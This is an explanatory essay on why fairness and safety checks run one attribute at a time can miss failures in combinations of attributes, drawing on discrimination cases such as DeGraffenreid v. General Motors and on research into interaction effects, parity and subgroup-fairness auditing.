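# Why Behavioral Guarantees Checked One Dimension at a Time Fail on Combinations

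## What it means to check one dimension at a time

Auditors usually test an AI system for fairness or safety one attribute at a time. They compare men with women, then older users with younger ones, then requests in English with requests in Hindi. A system can pass all of these comparisons and still treat older women badly, or mishandle a dangerous request in Hindi. American courts faced the same problem in employment law in the 1970s, and AI researchers who study it took the word "intersectional" from the legal scholarship that followed.

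### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

Five Black women sued General Motors and their union over the January 1974 layoffs at the company's St. Louis assembly plant. The plant dismissed its newest workers first, and the plaintiffs argued that this rule prolonged the effects of the company's past exclusion of Black women. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit reported the figures in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970, the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. Other women worked in the room that produced seats and upholstery, but none was Black. The company hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. When a recession came, the plant cut its workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378. The layoffs reached workers hired as far back as May 1968, so every Black woman in the plant except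 the janitor lost her job.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri declined to consider those women as a group. It would consider "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both." It ruled for General Motors on the sex discrimination claim, chiefly because the company had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so the seniority rule could not be perpetuating their past exclusion. It found that the plaintiffs had stated a race discrimination claim, but dismissed it without prejudice, which meant they could bring it again, and suggested that they join a race discrimination suit already pending against the company. Their lawyers had objected that the case was not purely about race. The judge replied that creating new protected classes, "governed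 only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", would open a Pandora's box.

General Motors therefore passed only one check, and the court left the other to be decided elsewhere. The opinion also omits the race of the company's female workers and the sex of its Black workers. According to the plaintiffs' account in Crenshaw's 2015 newspaper article, *Why intersectionality can’t wait*, the jobs open to Black workers were for men, and the jobs open to women were for white women. A Black man might get work on the factory floor and a white woman might become a secretary, but a Black woman could get neither job.

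The case is central to *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), an earlier and much-cited article by the law professor Kimberlé Crenshaw. She argued that antidiscrimination law works within a "single-axis framework", which considers disadvantage by race or by sex. White women's experience then defines sex discrimination and Black men's experience defines race discrimination, so the law protects Black women only to the extent that their experience resembles that of one of those groups. In her view, adding Black women to the existing categories would not fix this, because their experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism".

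Crenshaw points out in a footnote to the article that, by the trial court's logic, a white man who alleges reverse discrimination should also lose. He could not show race discrimination if the employer treated white women well, or sex discrimination if it treated Black men well. Yet Crenshaw found no case in which a court had rejected a white man's claim for combining the two. Courts apparently noticed a combination only when the plaintiff differed from the person they took as the norm.

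On appeal, the Eighth Circuit upheld part of the ruling on other grounds, reversed part of it, and said it did not entirely accept the lower court's reasoning. Three years later, another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, went further in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980). Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, had failed to win promotion at a Texas non-profit. The trial judge found no race discrimination, because a Black man got the job, and no sex discrimination, in part because women held 16 of the 36 supervisory posts. The Fifth Circuit held that the judge should also have considered the combined claim, and that fair treatment of Black men and white women was irrelevant to it. The federal statute forbids discrimination by "race, color, religion, sex, or national origin", and the court took the "or" to mean any or all of these. It added that employers were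 already barred from singling out women with young children, so it would be strange to let them single out women by race, which the statute itself names. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces the statute, took the same position in its compliance manual's *Section 15 Race and Color Discrimination* (2006).

### The terms

A *dimension* is one attribute, risk category, input factor or component that a check varies or examines by itself. Examples are race, the language of a prompt and the browser on which a program runs. A *single-dimension check* tests a property on each value of one dimension and averages over all the others. Statisticians would call it a marginal check, after the totals in the margins of a table. An *intersection*, or *cell*, is the set of cases that share given values on two or more dimensions, such as women over 60. In *DeGraffenreid*, the dimensions were race and sex,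 and the cell was Black women. The court's inquiry into sex was a single-dimension check that averaged over race.

*Interaction* needs some arithmetic. Suppose a bank approves 60 percent of all loan applications, 55 percent of those from women and 50 percent of those from people over 60. Being a woman goes with a shift of −5 points from the overall rate, and being over 60 with a shift of −10. If the shifts simply add, the bank will approve 60 − 5 − 10 = 45 percent of applications from women over 60. Interaction is whatever part of the combination's effect this sum does not predict: if the true figure is 30 percent, the interaction is −15 points. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, give the general form for two values *a* and *b*:

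Δ = (average in the cell) − (overall average + shift of *a* + shift of *b*)

They also warn that other attributes can distort the result. If the bank's female applicants over 60 are poorer than the rest, an auditor who uses only these two shifts will mistake an effect of poverty for an interaction. To avoid this, they propose estimating the effects of all the recorded attributes together in one regression.

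A cell can do badly without any interaction. The predicted 45 percent is already lower than the rates for women and for people over 60. According to Rahul and colleagues, many audits nevertheless report an intersectional effect whenever a combination fares worse than each of its parts, even though addition alone can produce that result. The researchers read Crenshaw's "greater than the sum" as a claim about interaction, but concede that this is a working definition and not the theory's own. That concession seems right, because Crenshaw was writing about legal doctrine and people's experience, and a difference between averages captures only some of that. The distinction may not matter much to the older women at the bank, since a rejection does the same harm whether two ordinary biases added up or a third one appeared.

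A *guarantee* is a statement that a property holds within a stated tolerance, on stated cases, with stated confidence. The bank's auditor might write, "For each sex and each age band, the approval rate lies within 12 points of the bank's overall rate, for applications of the kind received last year, with 95 percent confidence." The property is that each group's approval rate is close to the overall rate, and the tolerance is 12 points. The cases are applications like last year's, so the guarantee doesn't cover a new branch in another country. The confidence describes the auditor's method, which would certify a bank that exceeds the tolerance at most one time in twenty.

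The rate for women is 5 points below the overall rate, and the rate for people over 60 is 10 points below, so both are within the tolerance. Even if the two effects merely add, the rate for women over 60 is 45 percent, which is 15 points below the overall rate and outside the tolerance. The guarantee is still true, because it concerns the average for all women and the average for everyone over 60. Applications from women over 60 count toward both averages, but a reader who takes the guarantee as a promise about that group has confused it with a different property. The trial court in *DeGraffenreid* made roughly this mistake when it answered a claim about Black women with evidence about women.

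### Attributes in one case, parts in one event

A shoe shop can stock every length and every width and still have no short, wide shoes. That combination is an empty cell in the grid of lengths and widths. A single message to a chatbot also has several attributes, including language, topic, tone and length, and a tester can vary each one while holding the others fixed.

*Composition* means several requests, models, tools or updates acting together or in sequence. For example, a heater and a hair dryer can each correctly pass a test on their own because each draws less current than a household circuit allows, but running both at once trips the breaker.

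The difference affects what a tester has to do. The shopkeeper can find the missing shoe by sorting the existing inventory on length and width together, provided the inventory is long enough. The appliances' test reports contain no record of the two running at once, so a tester can use them to predict the tripped breaker only by knowing that currents add and which sockets share the circuit. If the effects of the parts do not simply add, or nobody knows which parts will be combined, someone has to test them together. Interaction, as defined above, can occur in either setting, and so can failure without interaction, as when the breaker trips only because the currents add.

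### Three rates

The property being guaranteed is very often that some rate is equal across groups. Suppose a filter screens 1,000 card payments for fraud, and 100 of the payments are fraudulent and 900 are legitimate. The filter flags 170 payments, 80 of them fraudulent and 90 legitimate.

The *selection rate* is the share of all cases that receive the outcome, here 170 out of 1,000, or 17 percent. In hiring, it would be the share of applicants who get the job. The *false positive rate* is the share of actual negatives, here the honest payments, that the system wrongly marks as positive. That is 90 out of 900, or 10 percent. People often confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 90 out of 170, more than half. *Calibration* applies to systems that output a probability. A filter is calibrated if about 30 percent of the payments it gives a 30 percent chance of fraud are fraudulent,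 and the same holds for every other probability it assigns.

An auditor can compare any of these across groups, but the choice matters. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022) explains that equal selection rates and equal error rates are generally incompatible when the outcome occurs more often in one group than another. Equal calibration likewise conflicts with equal error rates, except in trivial cases. A claim that a system is "fair" therefore has to specify which measure it uses. The false positive rate and calibration also depend on what actually happened, which is sometimes unknown. Crime data, for instance, tend to record arrests, and a group that the police watch more closely will show more arrests for the same conduct. The selection rate avoids this problem because an auditor needs only the decisions to calculate it.

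### Why separate checks are the norm

Most audits of how language models respond to identity still test one identity at a time, as Rahul and colleagues observe. One good reason is the number of combinations, which also alarmed the judge in Missouri. Six attributes with four values each make 24 groups to check, but there are 240 pairs of values from different attributes and 4,096 combinations of all six. As attributes are added, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of attributes, and the number of full combinations grows exponentially.

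The number of cases per group falls as fast as the number of groups rises. If an auditor has 10,000 cases, spread evenly, each of the 24 single-attribute groups contains 2,500, enough to estimate a rate near one half to within about 2 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. A cell defined by two attributes contains 625, and the margin widens to about 4 points. A cell defined by all six contains two or three, from which the auditor can learn almost nothing. Buyl and De Bie point out that researchers adopted group averages partly for their statistical power. Splitting the groups ever more finely loses that power. The stricter alternative is to require that similar individuals receive similar treatment, but this requires an unbiased test of who is similar, and devising one is about as hard as building the fair system.

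Plaintiffs have also lost because the group in question was small. Crenshaw describes *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), in which the courts refused to let a Black woman represent all women or all Black employees at the company, so she could use only statistics about Black women. Promoting two Black women to supervisory jobs would have brought their share up to the expected level, and the court would not infer discrimination from so small a shortfall. Moore's difficulty was in a sense the reverse of DeGraffenreid's, because the court did consider Black women as a separate group, but there were too few of them to prove discrimination.

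The last cause is administrative. Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, lists its protected traits, and an auditor who works down the list will write one check for each. Company safety policies tend to be organized the same way, with separate headings for weapons, fraud and self-harm, and a batch of test prompts under each. A failed check then points to a broken rule and usually to a team that must fix the problem, whereas a failure among, say, prompts about medicines written in Hindi by teenagers may be no particular team's responsibility. Buyl and De Bie note that borrowing categories from law makes the technical check as rigid as those categories. A list of traits can still be read as covering combinations, which is how the Fifth Circuit read the same five traits in *Jefferies*.

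## Why passing every single check says little about combinations

Imagine a population that is half Black and half white, half male and half female, with race and sex unrelated, so that each of the four cells holds a quarter of the people. A classifier, meaning a program that sorts cases into classes, accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, use this example to show how badly single-dimension checks can mislead. The acceptance rates are:

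| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares acceptance rates by race alone or by sex alone finds no difference, but the rates in individual cells of the table differ by as much as 100 percentage points, the largest possible gap. Comparing false positive rates doesn't reveal the gap either. If half the people in every cell are qualified, the classifier wrongly accepts half of the unqualified people of each sex and each race, although the false positive rate in each cell is either 0 or 100 percent.

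The name "fairness gerrymandering" comes from drawing electoral districts to favor one party, but fairness gerrymandering can happen without anyone intending it. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they trained standard models on real data.

### How much an average can hide

Suppose a system fails on a share *r* of the cases in a group, and a subgroup makes up a share *s* of that group. If the subgroup's own failure rate is *q*, its failures amount to *s* × *q* of the group's cases. They are some or all of the group's failures, so *s* × *q* cannot exceed *r*. Dividing by *s*, and remembering that no rate exceeds 100 percent, gives

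*q* ≤ min(1, *r*/*s*)

If a system fails for 5 percent of a group of 10,000 people, it fails for 500 of them. Those 500 could all belong to one subgroup. The failure rate would then be 25 percent in a subgroup of 2,000, or 100 percent in a subgroup of 500, with no failures in the rest of the group.

A cell belongs to several groups, and the auditor can use whichever group puts the lowest limit on the cell's failure rate. Say the system fails for 5 percent of women and 5 percent of people over 60, and women over 60 are a tenth of the women and half of the over-60s. The result for women would allow a failure rate of up to 50 percent among women over 60, but the result for over-60s allows at most 10 percent. Single checks limit a cell's failure rate least when the cell is a small part of every group it belongs to.

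*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) proves the same inequality for prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true answer with a stated probability. Its example is a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could be right for 95 percent of all patients and for none of those under 25. To guarantee 95 percent in every subgroup that contains at least a tenth of the patients, the doctor could demand 99.5 percent overall, since a 0.5 percent error rate concentrated in a tenth of the patients is a 5 percent error rate among them. But the ranges would then be much wider and so less useful. Barber and colleagues show that no method can do essentially better if its guarantee has to hold for every such subgroup and every possible population. A guarantee for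 each individual patient generally requires ranges that are infinitely wide on average. Newer methods can improve results for particular kinds of patient in practice, but *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that some of them still aim only at the average.

No imperfect classifier can give good results in every possible subgroup. Kearns and colleagues point out that one possible subgroup consists of exactly the people the classifier got wrong, and it fails completely there.

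The limit *r*/*s* is a worst case, and an auditor with data on individual failures can replace it with an estimate. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, choose a set of attributes, estimate the expected error for each combination of their values, and average over the share of the population with the highest expected error. Suppose a system's error rate is 2 percent for 80 percent of patients, 10 percent for another 15 percent, and 38 percent for the last 5 percent. The overall rate is 5 percent, and the rate for the worst-off fifth is 17 percent, below the *r*/*s* limit of 25 percent. If a hospital accepts error rates up to 17 percent, the system is good enough for every subgroup that is defined by those attributes and contains at least a fifth of the patients.

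Li and colleagues apply the idea to a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The model's errors varied significantly across combinations of age and race, a pattern that charts of age alone and race alone did not reveal. They calculate that an auditor would have to examine subgroups as small as 5 percent of the data to cover patients of every race aged 50 or over. The method doesn't require naming the disadvantaged group in advance, but its results are only as reliable as the estimate of how error depends on the attributes, and that estimate is hardest to make where there are few patients.

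### Separate effects and interaction

The earlier formula for interaction can be rearranged to give the rate in any cell as the sum of the overall rate, the effect of each attribute and their interaction. For the bank's female applicants over 60, that was 60 − 5 − 10 − 15 = 30 percent. To make this split unique, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, favor requiring the interactions to average to zero along every row and column of the table, weighted by how common each cell is. Whatever one attribute can explain by itself then counts as that attribute's effect, and the interaction is the remainder.

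Single-dimension checks miss interactions because they average over the other dimensions. When an auditor averages over race to find the acceptance rate for women, the interactions for Black women and white women cancel. In the example of Kearns and colleagues, the overall acceptance rate is 50 percent, the separate effects of race and sex are zero, and the interactions are +50 points for Black men and white women and −50 points for Black women and white men. The classifier therefore accepts everyone in the first two groups and no one in the other two, but a check by race or sex alone finds a rate of 50 percent for every group.

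Most interactions partly show up in checks of single attributes. Suppose a filter fails only on prompts that are both long and in Hindi. Half of all prompts are long, half are in Hindi, and the two attributes are unrelated. The overall failure rate is 25 percent. Each attribute adds 25 points when present and subtracts 25 when absent, and the interaction adds 25 points when both are present or both absent and subtracts 25 otherwise. A check on language alone would find failure rates of 50 percent in Hindi and 0 in English, which would reveal a problem but not that it is limited to long prompts. Lengerich and colleagues show that "both" and "either" contain the same kind of interaction with opposite signs, and that each is an exclusive-or ("one or the other but not both") with single effects added. The race and sex example is a pure exclusive-or, because the classifier accepts anyone who is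 Black or a woman but not both.

The split also depends on the makeup of the population. Suppose the classifier stays the same, but men now make up 80 percent of each race. It then accepts 80 percent of Black people and 20 percent of white people, so it fails the check on race, though it still accepts half of each sex. The interaction for Black men falls from +50 points to +20, because race alone now predicts much of their acceptance rate. Passing a single-dimension check therefore depends partly on the mix of cases, and the same classifier can fail when that mix changes.

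With more attributes, the sum gains a term for every pair, every triple and so on. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) defines a pure interaction of order *k* as variation that a set of *k* variables explains and no smaller set can. Ten attributes have 45 possible interactions of order two, 120 of order three and 252 of order five. If each attribute has two values, the ten form 1,024 cells, but single-dimension checks supply only 11 independent numbers, which are the overall rate and one gap for each attribute.

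### Parity: passing every smaller check

Checking pairs or triples of attributes as well may not help. If the outcome depends on whether the sum of the attributes is odd or even (its parity), an auditor learns nothing about it until they check all the attributes together. *Separable and Transitive Graphoids* (Geiger and Heckerman, 2013) describes the case of two fair coins with sides labeled 0 and 1. Seeing one coin after both are tossed doesn't help in guessing the parity of their sum, but seeing both determines it.

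Suppose prompts are in Hindi or English, long or short, and formal or informal, and all eight combinations are equally common. A filter fails whenever a prompt has an odd number of the traits "Hindi", "long" and "informal". It fails on half of all Hindi prompts. It also fails on half of all long Hindi prompts, because it fails on the informal ones, which have three of the traits, but not on the formal ones, which have two. Every check on one attribute or a pair of attributes finds a 50 percent failure rate, although the filter always fails on four of the eight combinations and never on the other four. This function is called parity, and it works for any number of attributes.

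Suppose there are *k* two-valued attributes and the auditor fixes all but one of them. The remaining attribute makes the total odd in half the cases and even in the other half, so the failure rate is 50 percent whichever values the auditor fixed. If the auditor fixes fewer attributes, the failure rate is an average over groups that each have a 50 percent rate, so it is still 50 percent. An auditor can therefore pass a system on every combination of up to *k* − 1 attributes without learning how its failures are distributed across combinations of all *k*.

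Any serious test would catch a filter that fails half the time, but the failure rate can be much lower when the attributes have more values. Suppose there are 20 languages and 20 topics, each numbered from 1 to 20, and the filter fails whenever the two numbers add up to a multiple of 20. If all the pairs are equally common, the filter fails on 5 percent of the prompts in each language and 5 percent of the prompts on each topic. Yet in each language, it always fails on one of the topics. Adding 20 numbered writing styles and including the style's number in the sum would hide the failure from checks on pairs too.

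Real systems have no particular reason to follow such a tidy rule, but averaging can conceal large differences without one. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, generated artificial populations with ten two-valued attributes and drew the probabilities at random. Each single-attribute rate then averages 512 cells, so by the law of large numbers these rates end up near one half. If the cells are equally common and their rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, a single-attribute rate will typically fall within about 1.3 points of 50, and every single-attribute check will look nearly perfect despite enormous gaps between cells.

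A failure that needs several conditions at once, like a capability that needs two parts, lies between these cases. Suppose a filter fails exactly when six traits are all present, and each trait appears independently in half of prompts. Among prompts with any given trait, the failure rate is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent, which passes a 5 percent limit. Among prompts with any given pair of traits, the rate is 1 in 16, or about 6 percent, so a check on pairs would catch the failure.

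### Small gaps that add up

As the bank's older women showed, a combination of attributes can fail a check even when the attributes don't interact, and it can fail by a wider margin when there are more attributes. U.S. regulators use a guideline called the 80 percent rule, which treats a selection rate below 0.8 of another group's as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose an employer's applicants differ in three unrelated traits, each of which half of them have, and each trait lowers the chance of selection by 8⅓ percentage points. Applicants with none of the traits have a 50 percent chance, those with one have 41⅔, those with two have 33⅓, and those with all three have 25. Each trait passes when checked alone, because applicants with it are selected 33⅓ percent of the time and those without it 41⅔ percent, a ratio of exactly 0.8. But applicants with all three traits are selected at half the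 rate of those with none, which fails the rule.

For each trait, the average selection rate is 33⅓ percent with it and 41⅔ percent without it, a ratio of exactly 0.8, so the employer passes all three checks. But applicants with all three traits are half as likely to be selected as applicants with none, because each check limits one gap and no check limits their sum. In general, if each of *d* attributes can shift a rate by up to *t* points and the shifts add, the rate for a combination can be as much as *d* × *t* points from the overall rate.

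Ratios can multiply instead. Molina and Loiseau give conditions under which the gap between cells follows exactly from the gaps on single attributes. Their Proposition 3.1 has two:

- The attributes are independent of one another in the population.
- They are also independent of one another among the people who receive any given decision.

Under these conditions, Bayes' rule turns the selection rate of a cell into a product:

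P(select | *a*, *b*, *c*) = P(select) × [P(select | *a*) / P(select)] × [P(select | *b*) / P(select)] × [P(select | *c*) / P(select)]

The best-treated cell has the most favorable value of every attribute and the worst-treated cell has the least favorable, so the ratio between them is the product of the ratios for the single attributes. For example, if selection rates are 50, 40, 32 and 25.6 percent for people with none, one, two and three disadvantaged traits, each trait satisfies the 80 percent rule, but people with all three are selected at only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 times the rate of people with none.

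That example needs a weaker version of the second condition, which Molina and Loiseau give in an appendix: the traits have to be independent among the people selected, but not among those rejected. If independence were required in both groups, rejection rates would also have to multiply. With rejection rates of 50 percent for people with no disadvantaged trait and 60 percent for people with one, the rate for people with two would have to be 72 percent. But 32 percent of them are selected, and the two rates cannot add up to more than 100 percent. *Algebraic Aspects of Conditional Independence and Graphical Models* (2017) contains the general result for two-valued variables. For a yes-or-no decision, it implies that if two such attributes meet both conditions of the full proposition, at least one of them has no connection with the decision. The full proposition therefore allows a gap on at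 most one such attribute, so gaps cannot accumulate across them.

Molina and Loiseau acknowledge that the conditions are "almost never randomly satisfied". Attributes such as age, income and marital status are related in most populations. Even when the attributes are unrelated, the classifier's decisions can depend on their combination, because it may use other information that partly encodes several of them. In their counterexample, a milder version of the race and sex example, the selection rate is one half for each value of two unrelated attributes, but either three quarters or one quarter for each combination of values.

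They therefore also prove a bound for the general case. It concerns a random pair: pick a decision at random, then two people at random from those who received it, and compare how likely their cells were to receive that decision. With probability at least 1 − δ, the logarithm of the ratio is no larger than

(sum of the single-attribute log ratios) + 2√2 × *s*\* / √δ

where *s*\* measures how far the attributes are from meeting the two conditions, and is zero when they meet them. The advantage is that an auditor can estimate *s*\* from the sample as a whole, without enough cases in every cell. The price is high. If *s*\* is just 0.1 and δ is 0.1, the extra term is about 0.89, and the guaranteed ratio for three attributes at 0.8 falls from 0.51 to 0.21. The remaining tenth of pairs has no guarantee, and it may include everyone in a small minority.

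The researchers tested the bound on a classifier that predicted poverty from 1990 U.S. census data, using sets of eight attributes. They concede that their bounds "are not very effective". The plain sum of the single-attribute log ratios did better, coming reasonably close to the true gap between cells on average. This is some evidence that accumulation, rather than parity-like interaction, explains much of what happens in real data. But they had to choose sets of attributes in which every cell contained people with each prediction, so the test left out the rarest combinations. The approximation improved when they merged closely related attributes into one, as far as the data allowed.

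### From intersections to single attributes, but not back

Checks on cells do carry over to single attributes. The overall rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for all the cells of women, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of those rates. If every cell has a failure rate of at most 5 percent, so does every group made up of those cells. If no two cells have rates that differ by more than 10 points, neither do any two such groups.

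Foulds, Islam and colleagues build a definition on this property in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018). A system is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome and every two cells, the ratio of their probabilities of that outcome lies between *e*<sup>−ε</sup> and *e*<sup>ε</sup>. Perfect equality corresponds to ε = 0, and the 80 percent rule to ε ≈ 0.223. They prove that a system that meets the definition for sex, race and nationality together also meets it, with the same ε, for every subset of those attributes, such as sex alone or sex and nationality.

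Their worked example is an imaginary university, with admission figures adapted from a study of kidney stone treatments:

| | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 88.2% |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 72.0% |
| Both races | 78.0% | 82.6% | |

The value of ε is 0.233 for gender, 0.867 for race and 1.511 for the two together. The largest gap is in rejections, where the university rejects 31 percent of applicants of race 2 and gender B and 7 percent of those of race 1 and gender A. When the 80 percent rule is applied only to admissions, the ratio is 0.94 for gender and 0.82 for race, so the university passes both checks. It fails when the rule is applied to combinations of race and gender, because the ratio between the worst-treated and best-treated combinations is 0.74.

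An auditor who relies on the single checks can also misidentify the group that is treated worst. Gender B has a lower admission rate than gender A within each race. Its overall rate is higher only because most of its applicants belong to race 1, which has the higher admission rate. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. An auditor who combined the two single results would look for the worst treatment among applicants of race 2 and gender A, although applicants of race 2 and gender B are admitted at a lower rate. Multiplying the two single ratios gives 0.77, which is better than the true 0.74, so the product rule isn't a safe worst-case estimate when the attributes are related.

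Whether small gaps in every cell guarantee small gaps in larger groups depends on how one measures a gap. Kearns and colleagues' measure, subgroup fairness, multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. Suppose there are 50 cells of women, each 1 percent of the population and 20 points below the overall rate, and 50 cells of men, each 1 percent of the population and 20 points above it. Every cell has a weighted gap of 0.2 points, but women as a whole have a weighted gap of half of 20, or 10 points. An auditor who uses this measure therefore has to check the larger groups as well as the cells, which with ten two-valued attributes means 59,048 groups instead of 1,024. Kearns and colleagues use the weighting because it makes results from a sample more reliable, but Foulds and colleagues object that it discounts harm to small minorities.

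### When single checks are enough

If a system's failure rate in a group is low enough, its failure rate in any large part of that group must also be low, however the dimensions interact. A system that never fails in the group never fails in any part of it. If it fails on 0.25 percent of cases in the group, its failure rate is at most 5 percent in any subgroup that makes up at least a twentieth of the group. But an auditor who sees no failures in 10,000 random tests can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.03 percent. A subgroup that makes up one case in a thousand could still have a failure rate of 30 percent.

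Single checks also suffice if the attributes are unrelated, their effects add, and the tolerances are strict enough. To keep every cell within 12 percentage points of the overall rate, an auditor with six attributes could allow each a shift of 2 percentage points. But it is hard to know whether the effects add, because even a scoring rule that treats each attribute separately can produce decisions in which they don't. Suppose applicants start with 100 points, lose 10 for each of two traits, and need 85 to pass. The effects add in the score but not in the decision, because an applicant with one trait scores 90 and passes, while an applicant with both scores 80 and is rejected.

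Geiger and Heckerman supply a condition that allows any kind of interaction among the attributes. If a decision is independent of each attribute at every setting of the others, it is independent of all of them together. To see why, start in any cell and move to any other by changing one attribute at a time. If no step changes the rate, the two cells have the same rate. With a tolerance of *t* points per step, cells that differ in *d* attributes can be up to *d* × *t* points apart. (The argument needs cases in the cells along the way.)

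Varying one attribute while holding the others fixed is a much stronger check than the usual single-dimension one, which averages over the others. It would expose parity, as well as the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, since changing anyone's sex reverses that classifier's decision. Holding the other attributes at one convenient setting, such as short, formal prompts, is not enough, because an interaction may appear only at a different setting. The tester can reduce the work by comparing the values of the first attribute overall, then those of the second within each value of the first, and so on. But with ten two-valued attributes, the tester must compare the last attribute's values within each of the 512 combinations of the other nine, which requires testing all 1,024 combinations.

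## Searching for unfair subgroups

A computer can check every combination of ten two-valued attributes if there is enough data. Thirty such attributes define more than a billion combinations, or about 206 trillion groups if the auditor includes those defined by only some of the attributes. Kearns and colleagues avoid checking each group by treating the audit as a search for the subgroup with the largest disparity, which they run with ordinary machine learning.

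### Size times gap

The auditor begins by choosing a *group class*, the collection of subgroups that the guarantee has to cover. Each subgroup *g* in the class is a rule that uses only protected attributes, such as "unmarried women". α(*g*) is the subgroup's share of the population, and β(*g*) is the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate, in either direction. A system satisfies *subgroup fairness* with tolerance γ if every *g* in the class meets the condition

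α(*g*) × β(*g*) ≤ γ

Suppose a lender approves 5,000 of 10,000 applicants, including 240 of the 800 unmarried women who applied. Unmarried women are 8 percent of applicants, so α is 0.08. Their approval rate is 30 percent, against 50 percent overall, so β is 0.20. The product of α and β is 0.016, which is the group's shortfall in approvals as a share of all applications. At the overall rate, the lender would have approved 400 of these women, 160 more than it did, and 160 is 1.6 percent of 10,000. The lender passes if γ is 0.02 and fails if γ is 0.01.

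To compare false positive rates instead, the auditor looks only at actual negatives. Here α is the share of the population who belong to the subgroup and are actual negatives, and β is the gap in false positive rates.

Multiplying by size can leave a small group with no protection. Since β cannot exceed 1, a group that makes up less than γ of the population always passes. With γ at 0.01, the lender could reject all 90 members of a religious minority among its 10,000 applicants and still pass. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that this violates "minimal justice", the principle that the standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups, least of all for those that already face discrimination. Such groups are often underrepresented in the data, which lowers the standard further. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer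 Optimization* (2026) adds that with many protected attributes, the size term largely determines the result.

The weighting can also discourage people from collecting data. Suppose a model is 90 percent accurate for most people and 50 percent accurate for one minority. If the minority makes up 1 percent of the dataset, its weighted gap in accuracy is about 0.004. If the developer recruits more members of the minority until they make up 20 percent, the weighted gap rises to 0.064, although the model treats nobody worse than before. More data would normally improve the model for that group, so Himmelreich and colleagues tested whether the improvement makes up for the extra weight. They trained models on growing samples of small subgroups. In two of the four datasets they describe in detail, the weighted gap rose for every small subgroup. In the other two, it rose at least initially for nearly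 all of them. It didn't rise when they added data proportionally from the whole population.

Himmelreich and colleagues accept that rates from small samples are unreliable, but would rather report the uncertainty than relax the standard. They ask whether the system is accurate enough for each group, and calculate a range for a group of *n* people:

accuracy ± 1.64 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / *n*)

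For 25 people and an accuracy of 80 percent, the range runs from 67 to 93 percent. An optimistic auditor, who presumes the system is fair unless there is evidence against it, would certify it up to 93 percent for this group, while a pessimistic auditor would certify only 67 percent. The figure for the whole system is the lowest for any group. This holds every group to the same standard, but it also lets a tiny group decide the result. In one of the paper's datasets, a group with a single member pulled the pessimistic figure below zero. The paper presents the two measures as illustrations and leaves the problem of testing many overlapping groups largely open.

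### Groups drawn around the errors

Someone can always draw a group around a model's mistakes, so a developer might dismiss any subgroup that an auditor finds. Kearns and colleagues answer this objection by considering only a class of groups whose rules are simple enough to have a limited *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of people that the rules can divide in every possible way. If the sample is also large enough, its weighted gaps are close to those in the population for all the subgroups at once. Kearns and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Zhang and Neill, which searches all possible subgroups and makes so many comparisons that some disparities will appear by chance.

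The rules are also limited to protected attributes. A model's errors usually depend on many other factors, so a simple rule about race and age will rarely match the pattern of errors closely. If one does, the developer has a real problem to explain. An auditor who still suspects a fluke can recheck the same subgroup's results on cases that weren't used in the search.

### Auditing as prediction

Suppose we try to guess the lender's decisions from the applicants' protected attributes alone. The lender approves half of them, so a blind guess is right half the time. If we instead guess "rejected" for unmarried women and "approved" for everyone else, we are right about 560 of the 800 unmarried women and 4,760 of the 9,200 other applicants, or 53.2 percent of all 10,000. The lender's bad treatment of unmarried women therefore lets us beat chance by 3.2 percentage points, twice the subgroup's weighted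 gap of 1.6.

The argument also works in reverse. Suppose a rule guesses the decisions with 53.2 percent accuracy. The people it marks "approved" must have more approvals than the overall rate implies, and the people it marks "rejected" must have fewer. Because the total number of approvals is fixed, the surplus in one group equals the shortfall in the other, so each group contributes half of the 3.2 points. The people marked "rejected" are therefore an unfair subgroup with a weighted gap of 0.016, found without anyone having named it.

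Kearns and colleagues prove these two steps as lemmas:

- If the overall rate is at most one half and a subgroup has a weighted gap of γ, then membership in the subgroup, or in the rest of the population, predicts the decisions with an accuracy of at least the overall rate plus γ.
- If the overall rate is at least one half and a rule predicts the decisions with an accuracy of at least the overall rate plus γ, then the people it picks out, or the people it leaves out, have a weighted gap of at least γ/2.

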